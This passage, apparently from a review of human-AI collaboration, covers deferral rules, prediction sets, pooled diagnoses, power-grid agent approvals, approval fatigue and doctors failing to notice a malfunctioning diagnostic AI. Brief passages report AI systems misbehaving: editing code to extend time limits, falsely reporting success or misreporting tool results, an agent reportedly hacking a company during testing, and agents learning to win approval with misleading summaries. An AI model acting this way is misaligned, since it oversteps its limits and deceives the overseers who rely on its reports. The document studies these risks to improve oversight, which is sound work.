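A division by function treats every case alike, so a radiologist who checks all the AI's fracture readings spends as long on the easy ones as on the hard ones. With deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out what such a rule should minimise:

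system loss = AI's errors on the cases it keeps + person's errors on the cases it passes on + cost of the person's time

For a single case, keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − P(AI right), and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − P(person right) + c, where c is the cost of the person's time measured in errors. The AI should therefore defer when:

P(AI right) < P(person right) − c

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays to check for fractures, and the AI's stated confidence on each type of scan matches its real accuracy.

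| Type of scan | Number | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear adult scans | 600 | 97% | 92% |
| Scans with metal implants | 200 | 80% | 90% |
| Blurred scans | 100 | 65% | 60% |
| Children's scans | 100 | 85% | 97% |

Let c be 0.02, which means that the hospital would accept 50 extra readings to avoid one wrong diagnosis. Five possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Radiologist's readings | Wrong diagnoses | System loss |
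|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Radiologist decides everything | 1,000 | 111 | 131 |
| Defer if the AI is under 70% confident | 100 | 113 | 115 |
| Defer if the AI is under 90% confident | 400 | 81 | 89 |
| Defer if the radiologist is better by more than c | 300 | 76 | 82 |

The 70% threshold is worse than having no radiologist, because it sends her only the blurred scans, which she misreads even more often than the AI does. The 90% threshold does much better, and no other threshold beats it, but it still sends her the blurred scans because it ignores her accuracy on them. The last rule leaves the blurred scans with the AI, which saves 100 readings and five errors. A hospital would do better to retake the blurred X-rays, but the formula leaves out that option. If the radiologist's time becomes more expensive, the AI should also keep the implant scans once c passes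 0.10 and the children's scans once c passes 0.12.

None of this would have been visible from the overall accuracies, which were 89.2% for the AI and 88.9% for the radiologist. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracy generally cannot produce synergy.

Mozannar and Sontag also showed how to train an AI to defer. They add "pass it on" to its list of possible answers. In training on past cases, the AI gets credit for the right answer, and also for "pass it on" whenever the expert got that case right. They proved that, leaving out c, an AI trained ideally in this way defers exactly where the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. This training can also help an AI that is too simple to learn every type of scan, because it can give up on the types that the radiologist reads well and concentrate on the rest. It cannot do this if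 engineers train it first and add a deferral rule later.

To learn such a rule, however, the hospital needs past scans with known diagnoses and a record of what its radiologists said about each scan. If several radiologists share the work, it needs this record for every one of them. Many methods assume that the expert in the training data is the one who will be on duty, as *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out. It instead describes each new expert by a small set of cases that he or she has already judged. When there are several experts, one common approach, in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), is to assign each expert a penalty for errors plus a fixed penalty for being consulted, which can be higher for a senior consultant. The best rule may also send most cases to a few experts, which *Optimized Deferral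 for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) treats as an obstacle to learning. In a hospital, this would also wear those experts out.

Some of the "experts" in this research are not people. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small text classifier passes its difficult cases to a large language model. This may well improve accuracy, but it adds no human judgement.

### Using prediction sets to decide when to ask

A deferral rule also needs a reliable sign that the AI is unsure, and a language model's stated uncertainty can be a poor one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared doctors and language models that graded answers to medical questions and could decline to judge. Doctors declined more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades were closest to the doctors' never declined at all. A model that often declines isn't necessarily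 safer, since it might be declining the wrong cases.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the AI's single answer with a list of plausible ones, called a prediction set. Suppose a hospital wants the list to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It runs the AI on several hundred past scans with known diagnoses and records the probability the AI gave to the right diagnosis for each scan. Suppose that probability was at least 0.30 for 90% of the scans. For each new scan, the list then contains every diagnosis to which the AI gives a probability of 0.30 or more. If the AI gives "new fracture" 0.92, the list has one entry and the AI's answer stands. If it gives "new fracture" 0.55 and "old healed fracture" 0.38, the list has two entries and the case goes to a person.

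*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this rule to robots that plan their actions with a language model, and gave a guarantee on how often they complete their tasks. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones and that a person picks the right answer whenever the list contains it. The guarantee also holds only on average. For example, if the lists contain the right answer for 90% of scans, but all the misses fall among the 60% of scans that get a single-entry list, the AI will be wrong on one in six of the scans it decides alone.

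Like the confidence threshold, prediction sets measure the AI's doubt but not the person's ability. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) offers a partial fix when there are several experts to choose from. If a prediction set contains more than one diagnosis, the method sends the case to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those diagnoses apart. A specialist with a mediocre overall record can therefore get the cases that suit her. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the method used 840 labelled cases per expert, where earlier methods needed 8,000, and it beat them with two of the three AI models tried. However, the nine skin experts were simulated, and the worst of them was no better than a random guesser. The method would also still send the blurred X-rays to a radiologist who reads them worse than the AI.

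Another option is to show the list to the person. Bary and colleagues describe earlier work in which experts did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could override it. However, experts who must choose from the list cannot give the correct diagnosis if it is missing. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that researchers know little about how people use these lists, and that no single experiment can show which level of coverage works best in general.

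### When the experts are busy

In the X-ray example, c was fixed. In a real department it rises and falls with the number of cases already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a limited pool of experts. The model answers each question several times, and the number of matching answers serves as its confidence level. It should defer when:

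accuracy at that confidence level < 1 − M / (cost of a wrong answer)

This is the earlier rule for an expert who is always right, with c replaced by M, the cost of one more review, including the delay it causes for everyone behind it. If the experts clear one question at a time and no more arrive, a question that joins an empty queue adds one unit of waiting, and one that joins a queue of nine adds ten. As the queue grows, the threshold drops, and the AI keeps questions that it would have passed to the experts when the queue was shorter.

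Saketos and colleagues ran 50,000 queries from a set of medical exam questions through a small language model with simulated experts. Taking the queue into account gave no benefit when the experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they could not.

The rule makes economic sense, but it should worry anyone who runs a critical process. An emergency department is busiest after a major accident, when its cases are likely to be the most unusual, and the rule would then leave the most decisions to the AI alone. If the queue is full, the AI cannot defer at all. A hospital could set a much higher penalty for wrong answers in dangerous cases, or exempt those cases from the queue altogether, but it would have to decide this in advance.

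### Pooling separate judgements

An organisation can combine the separate answers of a person and an AI instead of choosing between them, as the researchers did in the photograph study. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did the same with 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They used 40,762 responses from doctors, more than half of them still in training. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to rank the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

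Doctors and models often name the same disease differently, so the researchers first matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the doctor or model that gave it. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model lists the clot first, heart failure second and pneumonia third. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1.33 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot ranks first. The researchers set the weights using one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

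One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone, even though the five models together outscored 85% of the doctors on the cases those doctors had attempted. Replacing one member of a group of doctors with either of the two best models also improved the group. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single doctor supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. Doctors and models rarely made the same mistake, and with tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, wrong answers are less likely to match than right ones. That advantage shrinks when there are only two possible answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture".

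The study's cases were written vignettes, and the platform's editors may have chosen them for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones would leave less for a doctor to add. If a doctor has to decide whether to follow the pooled list, the difficulty of weighing advice returns, and the study did not test that step.

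Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a simpler method that ends with a decision. A person and an AI judge a case separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. For the earlier radiologist (80%) and AI (90%), with independent errors and an equally good second radiologist, this gives:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 92.8%

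The result is better than the AI alone because the second radiologist settles 80% of the disagreements correctly and needs to settle only 69%. Berger and colleagues tested the method by recombining more than 41,000 recorded human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. In all ten, it beat the usual arrangement of a person deciding with AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The difference came from people's reluctance to switch, which doctors also showed in the clinical studies. People who had already disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a new person agreed with the correct AI 71% of the time.

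But the second person, who broke the tie, was much worse than the first at catching the AI's mistakes. People who disagreed with a wrong AI stuck to their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the same hard cases fool people and AI alike. Together, these averages mean that the tiebreaker was right in about 62% of disagreements, as was the AI, so the method roughly matched the AI alone on average. It did worst on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance. An organisation that has to keep people in the decision could still gain a lot from the method, but one that fears the AI's rare mistakes more than its common ones might prefer to have a person weigh the AI's advice.

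Pooling people's judgements helps more when their errors are independent, but people working separately can still make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people were right 67.8% of the time on their own and 70.5% by majority vote. Independent errors would have given 75.6%, so shared mistakes removed about two thirds of the possible gain. People who had an AI's help during the task shared fewer mistakes and gained more from voting, so seeing an AI's advice doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

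### Learning from corrections

People's judgement can also enter through training. When a doctor corrects an AI's report, the AI can learn from her corrected version. Chatbot developers do something similar on a large scale when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In a working process, corrections are few and come from an unrepresentative selection of cases. If the AI passes on only the cases where its confidence is low, nobody checks the rest, and its confident mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time at some confidence level. There is a 17% chance that the first five answers people check at that level will all be right. A system that relies only on this record will estimate that the AI is always right at that level and stop sending those cases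 for review, so the estimate will never be corrected. An unlucky run of wrong answers does less harm, because the system keeps sending cases for review and the results soon correct the estimate. Errors in learning therefore tend to leave the AI with too much responsibility.

Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the record. By their formula, with 50,000 queries planned, five right answers out of five count as an accuracy of 7%, and a hundred out of a hundred as 88%. The system therefore defers heavily at first and less as evidence builds up. The researchers prove that the total extra loss from learning grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the average extra loss per query shrinks. A hospital would still need enough staff for the early months, when the AI passes on far more queries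 than it will later.

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts never make mistakes, but real experts do, so a system that learns from their corrections measures agreement with the expert rather than accuracy. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 86% of cases, and the AI looks much worse than it is. When a reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, the reviewer will approve its errors, which can make the AI look better than it is and lead to it being given more cases to decide. Bary and colleagues list several methods that learn from noisy or missing expert labels. Where later evidence exists, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, it is a better check than another opinion.

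Preferences are an even weaker guide than corrections. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that current training treats what people want as fixed and scores each answer separately. A programmer who has caught an AI's mistakes wants more explanation, then relaxes again when the AI seems reliable. An AI trained on which answers people like best in the moment could learn to avoid questions and expressions of doubt because they are annoying, even when they would prevent a later mistake. Chen and colleagues want developers to train AI on how whole stretches of joint work turn out. This is a reasonable goal, but their paper is a research agenda drawn from a workshop and does not test such a system.

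### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Knowledge of human errors | Human time | Independence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by function | Rough, for each function | The same for every case | Not needed | Occasional, to check that the division still fits |
| Deferral | Detailed, for each type of case and each person | Only the deferred cases | Not needed, as only one partner decides each case | Past cases with known answers |
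| Pooling | One overall weight, or none with a tiebreaker | Every case, plus 22% to 49% again with a tiebreaker | Essential | A sample to set the weights, or none with a tiebreaker |
| Learning from corrections | How often the corrections are wrong | Every case that somebody checks | The corrector must form a view of her own | Constant |

Deferral saves the most human time, but it requires the most advance knowledge, which few organisations have. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) also recommend that each hospital measure error overlap on its own cases before deployment. One way to do this is to start with pooling. If radiologists and the AI read every scan separately for a few months, and the hospital follows up the results, it will learn which types of scan each reads better. It can then let the AI keep some of those types. The hospital would no longer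 get human readings of those scans, so it should still send a random few to a radiologist. In the X-ray example, where the AI keeps 700 of every 1,000 scans, sending one in twenty of those to a radiologist would add 35 readings.

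## How do an AI agent and the people around it stay coordinated during the work?

After an organisation has divided the work, people and machines still have to stay coordinated while they do it. AI agents make this harder because they break a goal into steps and carry them out in other software, and circumstances can change between the first step and the last.

In a power grid, for example, each line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and the grid has to stay within its limits even if any one line or power station drops out. When a line is at risk of overloading, engineers can redirect power by switching equipment, ask power stations to change their output, limit consumption or use batteries. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that engineers work out these measures largely from experience and test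 them by simulation. They also describe an industry proposal for an AI assistant that would recommend measures in real time.

Suppose an agent also prepares the switching itself. At 14:00 it forecasts that rising wind power will overload a northern line at 16:00. It plans to shift some of the power to a southern line through six switching steps at a substation. The southern line is under repair, but the maintenance schedule shows it back in service at 15:30.

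### What joint work requires

At 14:20 the repair crew phones the operator to say that the job will run until 17:00. The agent still has the old finish time from the schedule, and the operator doesn't realise that the agent's plan depends on the line under repair. Neither has made a mistake yet, but they have lost common ground, the facts and assumptions that members of a group share and can count on each other to share.

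Chen and colleagues cite classic studies in which human teams also concentrated on information that all the members already had and neglected what only one of them knew. Good teams avoid this partly by learning who knows what, so they know whom to ask. Here the operator would need to learn that the agent takes its repair times from the schedule, and the agent's designers would need to connect it to whatever the crew actually updates.

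In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player" and treated common ground as a basic requirement of joint work. In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues, writing about interdependence between people and robots, asked that each party be observable, predictable and directable by the others.

An agent is observable if people can see its status, the information it has and what it intends to do. If the operator's screen showed "relies on the southern line from 15:30, according to this morning's schedule", she would spot the problem at once. People also have to be observable to the agent, which won't know about her phone call unless somebody records it.

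An agent is predictable if others can foresee its actions well enough to plan their own. If it never operates a switch without approval, the operator can work on another problem for ten minutes without wondering what it will do. Predictability can conflict with performance. An agent that revised its plan with every new wind forecast might find slightly better plans, but the operator would never know which plan to expect. A software update that changes which steps the agent takes without approval also makes it less predictable, even if the new version is more accurate.

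An agent is directable if others can change what it does. Buttons to accept or reject a plan allow this only weakly. The operator needs to be able to tell the agent not to use the southern line before 17:00 and get a new plan back. The agent also needs a way to prompt people, such as asking the crew to confirm a time.

Johnson and colleagues started with who depends on whom, and distinguished required from optional dependence. The agent cannot inspect the southern line, so it has to depend on the crew to do it. It can forecast demand without help, but an operator who has heard about a protest or a big sporting event could improve the forecast. A designer who asks only which party performs each step would provide for the required dependence and probably miss the optional one.

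### When an agent should bring a person in

People who give an agent a goal also let it decide how to pursue that goal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how goals, plans and execution can diverge as a result. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

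In the grid example, the agent could involve the operator at several points:

1. At 14:05 it shows her the plan before it does anything. She can still change the goal itself, for example by deciding that she would rather pay a power station to cut its output than depend on a line under repair.
2. At 14:10 it asks whether a transformer that two databases list differently is available. A question like this is worth the interruption if the answer would change the plan and the agent can't find it anywhere else.
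3. At 14:30 it reports that the plan would leave a neighbouring line at 85% of its limit, or above 100% if a football match draws more power than forecast.
4. At 15:05 it asks her to approve the switching.
5. At 15:40, after three of the six steps, a switch fails to respond. The agent stops and hands over the case with its history, including the steps it has completed, what it tried on the faulty switch, the current load on each line and the options that remain.

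Changing the plan is easy at 14:05, before anyone has moved any equipment. By 15:40 the grid is partway between its original state and the planned one, and it may be less able to survive the loss of another line than in either state. The plan should therefore mark the steps after which it is safe to stop. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

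### What a good approval request contains

A request has to arrive while the operator still has a real choice. Mussi and colleagues use a quantity called the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time that an action needs to take effect. The six switching steps take ten minutes, so she could approve them as late as 15:50. But if she rejects them, her fallback is to have a power station cut its output. If that takes 40 minutes, she has to order it by 15:20. A request at 15:45 would formally let her refuse, but refusing would leave her with only drastic measures, such as cutting off customers. The agent should therefore ask by:

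latest time to ask = deadline − lead time of the fallback − time to check the plan

If she needs 15 minutes to check the plan, this gives 15:05. The request should also include enough information for her to judge the plan, most of which she should be able to check without relying on the agent.

| What the request gives | In the example | Where the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Six switching steps, in order | The commands waiting in the control system |
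| The reason | The northern line will overload at 16:00 | Line measurements and the wind forecast |
| What the plan relies on | The southern line returns at 15:30 | The repair crew |
| The effects | All lines stay within limits, even if one more fails | A simulation that the control system runs itself |
| How to undo it | Reverse the steps, after a 20-minute wait for the switches to cool | Equipment records |
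| The alternative | A power station cuts its output | The station's operator |
| The time left | Decide by 15:20 to keep the alternative open | The clock and the station's lead time |
| What happens without an answer | The agent does nothing and alerts a second operator | The control room's own rules |

### Why the approver needs other evidence

An approver who sees only the agent's account can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research on how these accounts go wrong. Agents sometimes give reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions, or report success when they have failed. They also make up tools, call real ones with the wrong settings and misreport the results. The paper cites a finding that training models to reason better made these tool errors more common, so a more capable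 agent's account isn't necessarily more accurate.

An agent may report, "I simulated the plan and every line stayed within its limits," when the simulation never ran or when it tested an earlier version of the plan. The control system can rule out both problems by simulating the exact commands that are waiting for approval and then carrying out only those commands.

The simulation would not catch an error in the repair time, though, if it took the southern line's return from the same schedule as the agent. Both would then be wrong together, which is another case of error correlation. A one-minute call to the crew would be more useful than a second simulation. An organisation deciding what evidence to show an approver should check where each item originally came from, because items from the same source may repeat the same mistake.

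### Explanations and stated confidence

Developers often add explanations or confidence levels to help people judge an AI system. Earlier experiments showed that these make little difference to joint accuracy on average, and they can affect how much people rely on the system. Chen and colleagues conclude from previous studies that explanations don't reliably help people tell when a system will succeed or fail, and that they lead some users to rely on it too much and others too little. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can themselves be wrong, and that people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

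If an agent's stated confidence matches its record, about one in twenty of the plans it rates at 95% will be wrong. An operator who approves 200 such plans without checking them will let through about ten bad ones, and she can't tell from the rating which ten. She can still use the ratings to decide which plans to check first, but they don't account for anything the agent has no data on, such as a phone call from the crew.

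A statement like "this plan fails if the southern line is not back by 15:30" would help her more than a percentage because it gives her something to check, although none of the studies above compared the two directly.

How people react to a mistake also depends on what they think caused it. In behavioural experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, people kept relying on capable partners who sometimes erred, but withdrew quickly when they inferred deception. An operator who finds that the agent falsely reported running a simulation may stop using it even for tasks it does well.

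### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, the document listed controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight, in which people watch an AI system, detect its faults and step in.

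In one example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping a person compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The grid agent likewise needed to show the repair time it was assuming and let people correct it. Infobae also reports that OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and clearer guidance on authorisation.

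OpenAI also made the control and communication of side effects a "user-level" principle. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas a model may adjust lower-level guidelines, such as those on tone, based on context. If the levels still work that way, a model should not infer from an operator's impatience that she no longer minds side effects.

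The March article lists what a model should weigh before it acts. The model should avoid irreversible actions where it can, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, spare people bad surprises and prefer steps that somebody can undo, while balancing all this against finishing the task quickly. The article doesn't list steps that need permission, so the model largely decides when to stop and ask. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), working from a comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. An agent rarely needs help to see that it should ask before deleting a database. The hard cases are steps that a person may or may not have meant to authorise.

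It can also be unclear who has authority over an AI agent in a control room. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users', but this doesn't settle which of two users can approve a switching plan. A control room may have several users, including colleagues who cover other areas and operators of neighbouring grids. Mussi and colleagues note that operating rules designate a lead operator in advance. The developer of the grid agent would have to build that rule in.

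CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles. For agents, according to Mitchell and colleagues, the company emphasises getting the user's input at the start and having the agent come back to the user later. This interrupts people less, but the agent must recognise when it needs help, and the medical grading study showed that language models can be poor at that.

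Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and CNA connects the update to an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the software company Hugging Face during testing. A control room therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's training to prevent unauthorised switching. The control system can instead block any command that an authorised person hasn't approved, which works even if the agent misjudges its own authority.

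### How repeated approvals wear people out

Approval steps protect a process only if the approver pays attention, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design makes this unlikely. The user also has to supervise the agent, which means following a long stream of plans, tool calls and reasoning that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. When the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, people start to approve without looking closely, which developers call approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

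A simple calculation shows why the number of requests matters. A request is worth making if:

chance that the reviewer catches a fault × cost of that fault > cost of the review

Suppose a review takes five minutes and has a 2% chance of catching a fault. If the fault would take 1,000 minutes to fix, the review saves 20 minutes of repair on average, so the agent should ask for one. If somebody could undo the fault in 30 minutes, the review saves about half a minute and isn't worth doing. But the chance of catching a fault falls as requests pile up and the reviewer tires. Trivial requests therefore make reviews of important steps less effective, and an agent that asks about everything can be more dangerous than one that asks about a few things.

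Passi and Singh point out that people find a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because they grow complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues claim that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, an idea that goes back to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation."

They also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, ten of which contain a serious fault. If the plans are detailed and list their assumptions, she rejects eight of the faulty ones and, out of caution, four good ones, so she approves 88. If she sees the same plans as short, confident summaries, she rejects two faulty ones and one good one, so she approves 97. An agent trained on approvals would learn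 to write the summaries, which let through eight faulty plans instead of two, even if nobody intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues call this loop a potential one and don't measure it. Their position paper relies on evidence of varying quality. Research on automation bias is extensive, but much of the evidence about recent AI concerns chatbots and essay writing, and some of it comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment. The closest evidence on agents comes from experienced programmers supervising coding agents. These programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues make a good case that approval fatigue exists, but they give no figures for how often people approve without reading. A control room could measure this by recording how long operators spend on each request and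 how often they open the evidence.

### Remedies and their cost in time

Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that deliberately slow the approver down. Cognitive forcing makes people record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. In the grid example, the operator would note how she would handle the overload before seeing the agent's plan. The system could also ask her what assumption her approval rests on, which would direct her attention to the southern line. Other remedies reduce the number of approval requests. The organisation can specify which steps the agent may take alone, let it present a whole unit of work for review at once, and have software check anything that doesn't need judgement.

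Organisations also have to schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and make sure that whoever approves a plan doesn't gain from its approval. They can plant known errors among the agent's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. On a live grid, the control system would have to block any planted plan that the operator approved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measurements instead of the reviews.

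They don't estimate how much time this would take, but a rough example shows the scale. If an agent asks for approval 60 times in an eight-hour shift and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals take 20 minutes. If the operator first records her own view, runs a simulation and phones someone, each approval might take five minutes, for a total of five hours. If the agent instead groups the 60 steps into six plans, six five-minute reviews take half an hour. The operator then has only half a minute per step, so software has to check the details while she reviews the assumptions and the alternatives. Slowing people down is practical only if the organisation also cuts the number of requests. If the agent asks constantly, extra steps would probably make things worse.

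Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI*, a Polish report on the paper, calls the proposed remedy very inconvenient and asks whether workplaces leave time for checking or let people delay a task by questioning the result. That seems the right question. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. A manager who counts completed tasks will see every day that careful review slows the work, but will see its benefits only when something would otherwise have gone wrong.

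Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during the work. This argument is convincing for long tasks with irreversible steps, but weaker for a coding agent whose changes a programmer can inspect and undo later. They also argue that better tools help but can't fix a tiring shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. In the control room, a better screen would have revealed the faulty repair time, but only to an operator with time to read it.

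Time pressure is the hardest limit in a critical process, because an operator may have no time to write down her own view first between an alarm and a line disconnecting itself. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive measures, which engineers plan when they can foresee a problem, from remedial ones, which they activate in real time. A control room could do most of its careful review on the preventive side, much as the pilots looked up their landing speeds before they became busy. Each approval would need conditions, so that a plan approved in the morning lapses if the southern line's return time changes in the afternoon.

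## Can people catch the AI's mistakes?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people struggle to catch automation's mistakes, focusing mainly on process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get and the less reason they have to pay attention, which leaves them less prepared to take over.

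Practice matters because unused skills fade. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She will also be taking over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

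Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer keep their attention on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

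Bainbridge also saw a problem that neither practice nor attention would solve. A company installs automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". She was writing about computers that followed rules people had specified, and the problem is worse with AI systems that learn their own. She based her argument on other people's studies, but researchers have since tested much of it.

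### A diagnostic AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors and medical students would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw two pictures of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal with a recommendation from the AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

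The researchers had in fact chosen the AI's answers themselves. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer in the last block matched the AI's, so participants agreed with it on 42% of the recordings. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

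Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing. They classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise both. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors, because a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. The cognitive forcing group got 52% right in the last block, against 65% for the others. The experiment gives no sign that forcing helped, but it doesn't show that forcing does harm either. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

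The forcing group's first answers show how people did without advice. Their accuracy on these answers did not decline over the four blocks, even with the mismatched pictures. The recordings hadn't become harder, so participants must have lost accuracy after seeing what the AI recommended. Yet their confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, and faster than their trust in the AI. Across both groups, trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who had read the 96% figure doubted themselves instead of the AI.

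A simple calculation shows why that mistake is easy to make. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of recordings correctly, and her errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (what participants read) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

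When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, the doctor sees about two more disagreements in every ten recordings, which could be due to a run of hard recordings. Eight disagreements in ten would be hard to miss, but she can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong. Unless she learns the correct diagnoses, a doctor who trusts the 96% figure has some reason to conclude that she is the one making more mistakes than usual.

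A hospital can spot patterns that a single doctor can't. If forty doctors start to disagree with the AI more often in the same week, the AI is the most likely cause. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, using tools that track results across many patients, are better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions.

The experiment has several limits. It tested one small task, without a patient to examine or other test results to consult. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the AI's errors. They collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, and more than a third of the participants had not yet qualified, although experience made no difference to the results. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower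 or intermittent decline would probably be harder to notice, though a doctor who could examine the patient would have more information.

### What successful oversight means

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds when the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone and no worse than the person alone.

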